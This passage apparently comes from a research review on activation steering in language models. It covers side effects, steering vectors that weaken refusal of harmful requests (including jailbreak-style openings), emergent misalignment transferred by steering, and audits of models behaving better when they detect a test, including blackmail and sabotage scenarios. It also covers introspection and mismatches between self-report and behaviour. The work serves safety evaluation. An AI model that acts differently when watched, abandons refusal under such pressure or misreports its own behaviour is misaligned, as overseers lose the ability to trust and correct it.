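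It reports two overall numbers. Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieves,

(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures how much the scores for other behaviours change. In both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a difference-of-means direction throughout the network was the most effective of five methods but also caused the most entanglement.

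Reasoning and factual accuracy, which earlier studies usually checked, changed relatively little. Sycophancy and human-like self-description changed more, and steering one primary behaviour also affected the others. A steered model can therefore score normally on a benchmark like MMLU even though it responds to users differently. Each social behaviour had only 110 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Siu and colleagues also cut off written answers at 64 tokens, which leaves little room to observe the elaboration pattern.

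They tried two ways to reduce entanglement. The first rejected any direction that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set KL divergence. Dropping this check often made steering slightly more effective but increased entanglement. The second, conditional steering, applies the vector only when the prompt's activation is similar enough to a reference vector. It often reduced entanglement with only a small loss of effectiveness, though for some behaviours it lost substantial gains.

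A single score can also hide what steering did to the target behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of steering pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate metrics did not show this difference.

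A score that combines relevance and balance can rise even as a model gives more stereotyped answers. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 30% contradict the stereotype and 20% are unrelated to it. The score multiplies the share of answers that are related by their balance, which is twice the smaller group's share of the related answers. This gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If steering eliminates the unrelated answers and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, the score rises to 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, but 62.5% of answers are now stereotyped. Reporting the three percentages separately would reveal this increase.

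Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions, which makes it harder to change one behaviour without changing others. This is a hypothesis, but the result is a good reason to repeat side-effect tests after fine-tuning, even if the steering vector stays the same.

### Limiting side effects by constrained optimisation

Weaker steering usually causes fewer side effects, but it also changes the target behaviour less. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* generally found this trade-off when it tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 15 metrics. No activation-steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline did without causing larger side effects overall. When the prompts were in other languages, the target effect often remained, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

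*RealControlBench* (2026) states the general trade-off as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the intervention with the largest gain in the target behaviour among those whose loss on the underlying task stays below a limit. For instance, if three settings gain 10, 20 and 30 points in the target behaviour and lose 1, 2 and 8 points of task accuracy, the second is the best choice under a limit of 3 points.

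*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* sets the constraint the other way round. It fixes how closely the activation must align with the steering vector and then minimises the disturbance to everything else. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the steering vector, all of length 1. For another feature with direction f, steering changes the alignment by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over many features gives the collateral damage,

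(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ

The method minimises this quantity over all x that have length 1 and a chosen cosine with d. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the paper computes Σ from activations on ordinary text instead. This penalises changes more heavily along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large.

Suppose h = (1, 0, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and the required cosine is 0.6. Spherical steering rotates h directly towards d, to (0.8, 0, 0.6). If another feature lies along (0, 0.8, 0.6), the activation's alignment with it rises from 0 to 0.36. The point (0.66, −0.45, 0.6) has the same cosine with d and keeps that alignment at about 0, but it retains less of the original first coordinate. The matrix Σ determines which of these changes matters more. When all directions count equally, spherical steering reaches the best point.

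Spherical steering is the right comparison because it differs only in not using Σ. The table shows averages over rotation angles from 0 to 180 degrees. The target effect is how often steering produces a behaviour that the models' training discourages, and accuracy is averaged over six small benchmarks.

| Model | Target effect, spherical | Target effect, constrained | Accuracy, spherical | Accuracy, constrained |
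|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The gains are small and mixed. In Qwen, the constrained method lost about a tenth of the target effect and didn't improve accuracy, so fixing the cosine with the steering vector doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Accuracy on mathematics word problems rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points in all four models. That test requires written solutions, where damage is easier to see, but it has only 100 problems. The extra computation made generation 0.9% to 4.0% slower than it was without steering.

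The paper also reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy in Qwen. This doesn't show that minimising the damage preserves accuracy, because the data points come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase the damage and lower accuracy even if the damage itself had no effect on accuracy.

Other methods protect a behaviour that the researcher names in advance. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a direction and remove the steering vector's component along it. They train the direction to restore the protected behaviour as far as possible. On prompts for the target behaviour, they also require the KL divergence between the model's outputs under the original and new vectors to stay below a tolerance. During training, the penalty for exceeding the tolerance grows until the constraint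 is roughly met. A smaller tolerance preserves more of the target effect but repairs less of the side effect, so they use the smallest one that brings the protected behaviour close to its original level.

*OPIUM* (2026) instead optimises the whole vector to make later activations match those of a model steered towards the target on one set of prompts, and those of the unsteered model on another. *STR* (2026) trains a replacement for part of the model's computation, using examples of the behaviours to preserve. All three methods require the researcher to specify which behaviours to protect, and a typical vector in Ong and colleagues' experiment had 22 to 33 side effects. Preventing one side effect may leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so the researcher has to measure the wider set of behaviours again with the new vector.

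## Loss of refusal and other safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious crimes, weapons and similar harms. Steering can weaken this refusal even when the vector has a harmless purpose, such as changing a model's personality or making it less cautious about innocent questions. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this side effect for vectors built from harmless data. How much refusal weakens depends on the model, the steering strength and the wording of the requests, and researchers disagree about whether it can be predicted from the vector alone.

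### Random vectors and vectors with harmless meanings

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured refusal on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. They steered activations at both the prompt and answer tokens, and a language model judged each answer safe or unsafe. With 1,000 random vectors, 17% of answers from Llama-3-8B and 10% from Qwen2.5-7B were unsafe. The rate for Llama-3-8B ranged from 6% to 27% across categories. With 1,000 sparse-autoencoder directions, added at a later layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of answers were unsafe.

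On a single request, at the same layer and strength, autoencoder directions produced 2 to 4 percentage points more unsafe answers than random ones. A later version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from a 2026 workshop, no longer ranks autoencoder directions as more harmful and calls their harmful potential "comparable" to that of random ones. It reports unsafe answer rates of 1–13% for random vectors, compared with 2–27% in the original.

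A direction's meaning did not predict whether steering with it would make answers unsafe. In the 2025 version, 668 of the 1,000 autoencoder directions led to unsafe answers on at least five requests, and the worst, labelled "brand identity", did so on 49. These counts may be too high, because the rates in the later version were lower. A direction that weakened refusal on one request was often hardly more likely than average to weaken it on another, so testing only a few requests can easily miss the problem.

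The rate of unsafe answers rose with steering strength and then fell. It fell because very strong steering made the text incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. A low rate at high strength may therefore mean only that the model is producing incoherent text.

### Why another study found almost no effect

In the random-vector control by Ong and colleagues, the judge's scores changed by only about 0.007 points. The two experiments differ in three ways.

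| | Korznikov and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the random vectors | 1.5 or 2 times the average activation norm | About 0.15 times the typical norm |
| Prompts in the study | Clearly harmful requests | Six sets, one of them with borderline requests |
| Measure | Share of answers judged unsafe | Average change in a score from 1 to 4 |

The figure of 0.15 assumes that Ong and colleagues ran the control on Gemma-3-4B, at 7.5 times the most common strength for that model, 0.02. A perpendicular push of 0.15 times the activation's norm turns the activation by about 9 degrees, while a push of twice the norm turns it by 63. After normalisation, every component of the original activation, including whatever marks the request as harmful, keeps 99% of its size under the smaller push but only 45% under the larger one.

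The prompts and the measure could also hide a real loss. Suppose a refusal scores 4, a compliant answer scores 1, and a random vector turns 10% of refusals into compliance. The average score on harmful requests falls by 0.3. If only one prompt set in six contains such requests, the overall average falls by 0.05, which is below the 0.1 points that Ong and colleagues could typically detect. Their slopes also cover both positive and negative strengths, so a vector that weakens refusal equally in both directions has a slope of zero.

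The results probably disagree mainly because of steering strength, since even a drop of 0.05 would be seven times what Ong and colleagues measured. But their control was small, so it is weak evidence about refusal in particular. Running the same harmful requests with random vectors from 0.02 to 2 times the activation norm would show whether strength explains the disagreement.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the loss?

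One way to find a refusal direction is to subtract the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. Steering with a vector that points partly against this direction should weaken refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured the share of JailbreakBench requests that received an unsafe answer.

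With plainly worded requests, steering usually changed this share by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests also contained simple wording meant to discourage refusal, some vectors raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. The direction of the change didn't follow from the trait. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made refusal more common, including on harmless requests, while one for self-awareness made it less common.

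Under one of the two altered wordings, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in these changes across vectors in five models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen. Judging by the reported p-values, each model was tested with only about nine vectors. Li and colleagues featured this wording because its effect was clearest.

The fitted line was much steeper in large models. In Qwen 32B, a 0.1 drop in the cosine was associated with an extra 19 percentage points of unsafe answers per unit of strength, compared with 4 in Llama 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. But they did not normalize the vectors before scaling them, so a unit of strength may simply have meant adding a longer vector in some models than in others.

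The effect of Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors on refusal needs another explanation. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction is typically about 0.016, so adding a random vector with twice the activation's norm moves the activation along that direction by only about 3% of the original norm. If the vectors worked through one shared refusal direction, each should also weaken refusal on many requests, but their effects transferred poorly between requests. Diluting the original activation may bring many requests close to the point where the model complies, and the particular vector may then determine which ones cross it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

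Ong and colleagues measured each vector's cosine similarity to a refusal direction and its effect on a strict-refusal score, then correlated the two. If overlap protected refusal, the correlation should be positive. It was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in their three models, and none of the 95% confidence intervals extended above 0.19. They used 46 to 51 vectors per model, far more than Li and colleagues, but most of their prompts gave the model no reason to refuse. Their score also counted heavy caveats as strict refusal, whereas Li and colleagues counted only unsafe answers.

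These results are compatible if overlap is one cause among several. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If that component caused most of the damage, removing it should have helped much more, although later layers could have restored it. The cosine may still predict well because vectors that oppose the refusal direction also oppose other directions involved in refusal. A strongly negative cosine is therefore a good reason to worry about a vector, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe.

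### Refusal that holds only under ordinary wording

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used steering to reduce this over-refusal, then ran three checks. The general check covered fluency, school mathematics and exam questions. The control check tested whether the model still refused harmful requests. The robustness check paired each of 100 harmful requests with 25 openings intended to get round refusal, which gave 2,500 prompts.

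Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The examples they used to build the vectors included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would preserve this behaviour. They also chose the steering strength that best balanced answering harmless questions and refusing harmful ones. The table gives their results before and after difference-of-means steering.

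| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with altered openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General abilities mostly survived, and safety on plain requests changed little. Someone who ran only those tests would have approved most of these vectors. With altered openings, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One method makes the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal, but its safety scores fell by 9 to 25 points. This is further evidence that avoiding a single refusal direction isn't enough to preserve safety.

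Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. In layer 20 of Qwen, harmful requests with altered openings had activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer requests in that region will affect both kinds. Their evidence is a plot of only two principal components, which illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

Steering can also harm safety behaviour other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflicted. The steered models did so, and they still answered correctly when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading documents led them to wrong answers more often.

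### Learning which component to remove

Li and Kasneci designed their constrained repair, which they published in August 2026 as CAST, to protect refusal. It removes a learned direction from the steering vector, and its general version then restores the vector's original length. On harmful requests, training minimises the sum of the following term over a small set of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "cannot":

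p × ln(p/q)

where p is a word's probability without steering and q its probability with the repaired vector. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the word contributes 0.42. If q rises to 0.8, it contributes −0.17, so training can make refusal stronger than it was before steering.

A KL limit preserves the target behaviour, and a similar constraint keeps refusal words from becoming more likely on harmless prompts. Both were necessary. In Llama 8B with a corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 13 percentage points without the constraint on harmless prompts and by 50 without either constraint. Without the KL limit, the target behaviour moved in the wrong direction.

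Li and Kasneci tested three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of altered prompt, three of which were not used in training. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers, with the share for the worst combination of behaviour and prompt type in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
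| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the known refusal direction helped noticeably only in Qwen 14B. Removing the learned direction brought the rates close to or below those of the unsteered models. The repaired vectors' target effect averaged 88% of the original in Qwen 14B, 105% in Qwen 7B and 113% in Llama. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, false refusals rose by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector.

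Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that produces the target behaviour. Their results show that a better vector exists, but not quite that the original contained a harmful part. Suppose the first coordinate is the target behaviour, the second is refusal, and the vector is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (0.28, −0.96) gives (0.92, 0.27), which keeps most of the target effect and adds a push towards refusal. Such a push could explain why rates of unsafe answers fell below those of the unsteered model. It can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen 7B the repaired vectors also reduced unsafe answers when applied with a negative strength, which would reverse the push.

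The method's optimisation may stop at a suboptimal solution or one that slightly violates a constraint. The main tests covered only three behaviours, chosen because they respond well to steering. Removing more directions didn't improve the balance between safety and the target effect. With two removed, unsafe answers fell a little further in one test, but more than half of the target effect disappeared.

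### Vectors taken from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., June 2026) reported that steering can transfer the effect to a model without that fine-tuning. The steering vectors represented the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original.

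In Qwen3.5-27B, steering with a vector derived from insecure code increased the rate of harmful answers from near zero in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. In most categories, the rate was at least as high as in the model fine-tuned on that code. The steered answers also contained less stray programming content, so they were more relevant to the request. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

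Harmful answers became more common as steering strength increased, then less common as the text became incoherent. Cao and colleagues counted only answers that were both harmful and coherent, so the decline at high strength isn't a return to safe behaviour. Steering middle-to-late layers generally had the strongest and most stable effect. The effect appeared in several model families, but its severity varied considerably with model size and layer.

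This breadth contrasts with the poor transfer that Korznikov and colleagues found, probably because their vectors were random and had no connection to harmful behaviour, while these contain whatever the fine-tuning changed. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the experiment mainly shows a broad loss of refusal. Evidence of broader misalignment would have to include harmful answers to ordinary questions.

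### Safety tests before use

A steered model needs its own safety tests, because the unsteered model's results may no longer apply:

1. Give it clearly harmful requests from many categories, at the exact layer, strength and token positions planned for use. Count refusals, unsafe answers and incoherent answers separately. Even with no unsafe answers to 100 independent requests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.
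2. Repeat these requests with altered wording, including kinds of alteration that played no part in building or tuning the vector. Run the unsteered model on the same prompts, since its refusal may already be weak there.
3. Ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, to detect any increase in false refusals.
4. Repeat the first two tests with many random vectors of equal length. If they weaken refusal just as much, the push is probably too strong.
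5. Test other safety behaviours. In *SteeringSafety*, the 2026 version of the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, steering against refusal worsened commonsense moral judgement by up to 26%, and steering on hallucination shifted political views to the right in some models and to the left in others.
6. Repeat all of these tests after fine-tuning the model, changing the strength or repairing the vector.

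## What a steered model can show about an unsteered one

Researchers sometimes steer a model to learn about how it works unsteered. For example, they weaken an internal signal that a conversation is a test, then use the result to predict how the model behaves with real users. The experiment shows only that adding a particular vector changes a particular output. The prediction also assumes that the unsteered model has similar internal states when it processes ordinary text, though steered activations almost never exactly match any that a prompt can produce.

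### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

The injectivity theorem shows that different prompts almost always give different activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether some prompt could also produce each steered activation. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many prompts, so their activations at any layer are separate points in a continuous space. Steering reaches one of these points only if the steering vector exactly equals the difference between that point and the original activation. A vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of doing so.

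Real steering vectors aren't random, though. A difference-of-means vector depends on the same weights as the activations themselves, so the proof has to rule out a systematic match. For a steered prompt and a candidate prompt that might reproduce its activation, let

g(θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

where θ stands for the weights, r is the steered prompt's activation just before the vector is added, v is the steering vector and r′ is the candidate's unsteered activation. As in the injectivity proof, a single choice of weights with g above zero is enough to show that g is almost never zero.

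Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for each way in which two prompts can differ. If the last tokens differ, for example, they set all weights to zero except the embeddings of these two tokens, e₁ and e₂, which they make perpendicular. The activations are then e₁ and e₂, so v would have to equal e₂ − e₁. That happens only if every text on one side of the contrastive pairs ends in the second token and every text on the other side ends in the first.

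The theorem makes the same assumptions about the model and its training as the injectivity theorem. It also requires at least two texts on each side, some difference in length between the sides, and no position where all texts on one side have the same token. Mishra and colleagues say that practical datasets meet these conditions, but chat prompts usually break the last one because they share template tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, since a token shared by both sides cancels in the difference. The proof would also need adapting to the tested models, which encode position inside attention, because some of its constructions add position embeddings at the input. Another theorem shows that a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

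Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered them away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten other prompts, then tried to recover each prompt from the activations, one token at a time. The search recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token in every steered case. It also failed in a model with 4-bit weights, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

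### What an exact mismatch leaves open

The theorem applies equally to a push of length 0.000000001, which would have no visible effect on the output. If prompts could reach every multiple of 0.001 on a number line, a randomly chosen number would almost surely match none of them but would never be more than 0.0005 from the nearest. So a mismatch doesn't show that the steered model behaves in a way that no prompt could produce in the unsteered model. Showing that requires knowing how close the nearest prompt comes and what the model does there. Mishra and colleagues leave measuring closeness to future work.

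In experiments on small models, choosing the nearest token at each position usually recovered the original prompt, which the unsteered model answered normally, without the steered behaviour. But the search considered only prompts of the same length and fixed each token before trying the next, so it could have missed a better match.

The experiment also included longer prompts that began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. The same behaviour can therefore arise from different internal states.

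A comparison on 572 harmful requests also separates behaviour from activations. The table shows how often a model's answer contained no recognised refusal phrase. For the third column, the researchers forced the model to start its answer with a compliant word.

| Model | Plain request | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
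| Llama-3-8B, trained to resist disturbed activations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first two models, forcing a word was nearly as effective as steering. It uses only text, but it requires some control over the answer. In the third model, steering worked but forcing a word did not. A successful steering attack therefore doesn't show whether a text attack would succeed, and researchers have to test both.

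To argue that a steered result carries over to an unsteered model, a researcher would need a prompt whose activation is close to the steered one. That distance could be compared with the distance between activations for paraphrases of the same request. The predictions that follow from the two activations should also have a small KL divergence, because even close activations can lead to different outputs if the edge of a plateau lies between them, and activations far apart on the same plateau can lead to similar outputs.

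### Audits that weaken a model's sense of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic tried to measure this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). It built four vectors from pairs of prompts in which one suggested a test and the other did not, such as descriptions of a simulated conversation and an ordinary one. It subtracted each vector at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation norm in the middle layer. Higher strengths started to cause incoherent or odd answers.

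The control vectors, which the card calls random, also came from contrastive pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Unlike random directions, they therefore also control for how the vectors were built.

Subtracting the vector for simulated versus ordinary conversation made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and moderately raised its rate of misaligned behaviour. The steered rate was higher than the unsteered rate of Claude Opus 4.5 but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero under every vector in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

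Using these results as a forecast for deployment takes three premises:

1. The vector reduces the model's internal assessment that it is in a test, and not just how often the model mentions one.
2. The vector changes nothing else that affects the behaviour.
3. In deployment, the unsteered model behaves like the steered one.

Anthropic checked the first premise with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle examined 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail scenario, and an answer counted as test-aware if any of the 50 readings suggested awareness. Steering substantially lowered the rate of test-aware answers, but it remained fairly high. The near-zero rate of blackmail is therefore weak evidence about a model that believes the situation is real. However, the absolute rate of awareness is hard to interpret, because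 if the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, 64% of answers would count as aware by chance.

The second premise is doubtful for misuse. Anthropic points out that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in deployment as well as in tests. If so, subtracting the vector would weaken a safeguard the model normally has. A useful control would be a vector of equal length that lowers the model's suspicion of a user's motives but is unrelated to tests. If this vector increased misuse just as much, the increase wouldn't be specific to beliefs about testing. To test the third premise, researchers could rewrite the scenarios to look more like real use and check whether the unsteered model's behaviour changes in the same way.

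Anthropic used several such checks in another project on Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers compared them with independent evidence. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

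Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Testing came up in the descriptions more often for evaluation transcripts than for real user traffic, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. Both comparisons use unsteered runs, so they don't depend on whether a steered activation is natural.

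The researchers also used descriptions to build steering vectors. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme in only about half of attempts, so a description can capture only part of what causes the output.

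Results from steered and unsteered runs can also support each other. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, steering towards calm and other positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In unsteered transcripts, the same emotion signals were higher than usual just before such actions. This agreement makes it more likely that steering reproduced an effect that also occurs without it, although in the unsteered runs the situation could have caused both the emotion signal and the action.

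Such audits may become harder to run. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that weak steering fails because capable models recover from it, and strong steering fails because it makes them incoherent. If the range of effective strengths between these extremes shrinks as models improve, it could eventually disappear. The post reports a small test in which Gemma 3 models were steered toward calling a caracara (a falcon) an owl. This worked in the smaller models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

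Commenters objected that this was the simplest form of steering and that better vectors might keep working. Making a model state a false fact may also be unusually hard. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, so a single intervention is less likely to override them, whereas a model's guess about being in a test may be less firmly held. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that it still had a usable range. An audit can guard against the problem by measuring whether awareness fell, since unchanged behaviour is uninformative if it didn't.

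### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that even human introspection is disputed, and that some philosophers consider it an illusion. Lindsey tested a narrower question by building a vector for a concept such as bread, adding it to the model's activations, and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the model's answer.

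*Introspection or entropy?* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In a variant that asked about "anything unusual", Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. Lindsey (2026) concludes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models have some awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

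Alternatively, the vector may simply make the model more likely to say yes. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises this objection to yes-or-no questions about injections. Suppose an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 30% when the question is about an injected thought. If it does the same when the question is whether Paris is in Germany, the model hasn't detected anything. *Introspection or entropy?* describes such a test and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection. Trials without an injection can't reveal the problem, because they contain no vector to shift the answer.

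A general shift towards "yes" is a weaker explanation when the model names the concept correctly, but a bread vector also makes the word "bread" more likely. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* discusses this kind of problem as causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that avoids the internal state. The paper found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion. It also cites work in which other large open models could detect a disturbance without identifying the concept, which resembles the earlier finding that models can tell which of two sentences had noise added to its activations.

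Removing the vector before asking the question prevents it from affecting the answer directly. *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) did this with emotion vectors in Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6. Kalfus added an emotion vector, a control vector or no vector while the model processed a fixed answer to an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works. He asked about emotions only afterwards. Later tokens can still attend to the steered ones, so information about the vector remains available.

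*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) also injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection in its written answers, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the nine possible concepts and the model's answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification, so the answers carried only partial information about the concept.

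In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models. Models deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AIs, and he examined how these denials relate to accurate reports. The denials could hide detection, as they may have in Kulveit's Qwen model. Shiller also tested explanations that don't involve introspection and found that they could account for much of the apparent introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that they weaken the case for introspection. He couldn't test the leading companies' own models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection, and says it is up to researchers with access to those models to show that they differ.

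Even a clean result would not show that a model that detects an injected concept can also report an ordinary thought. That inference assumes that the vector creates much the same state as thinking about the concept, that the report depends on this state and not on the vector directly making certain words more likely, and that the model would detect the state equally well if ordinary text had caused it. Researchers can test the second assumption by removing the vector before asking the question and using other concepts' vectors as controls. Testing the other two requires states that arise without injection. Researchers could ask a model to keep one of several concepts in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, then compare its later report with a probe's reading of the activations. Such a test seems feasible because Lindsey found that models can change their activations when told to think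 about a concept.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Asking a model how it would act takes less work than testing it. To find out whether a model's answers match its behaviour, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon, and risks losing its winnings by going too far. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities. They ran the games and questionnaires in separate sessions so that neither could influence the other.

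The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table gives each group's median effect as a multiple of the standard deviation for random vectors. Effects within about 3.5 standard deviations of the average for random vectors don't count as reliable.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
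| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the last two groups reliably affected self-report in 31 of 40 tests, but had no reliable effect on behaviour in any of 40 tests, even at higher strengths. There were only eight random vectors per model, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the contrast between 0 and 31 is too large for this to matter much.

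Vectors built from instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from shortcuts such as a preference for large numbers. After the researchers removed the components along twelve such shortcuts, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for vectors built from the model's own choices. The choice-based vectors aren't general risk vectors either, since they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

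Kocielnik and colleagues then added a vector for behaviour to one for self-report. The behaviour and self-report scores moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the scores moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. Someone with access to the activations can therefore make a model describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks. This conclusion does not depend on any assumption about natural activations, because it concerns only steered models.

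Concluding that an unsteered model's questionnaire answers are poor evidence of its behaviour also requires evidence that the vectors represent the causes of its ordinary reports and choices, and that these causes vary separately when nobody is steering. The vectors being nearly perpendicular isn't enough, since quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Even separate causes could rise and fall together in ordinary use, and the questionnaire would then still predict the choices.

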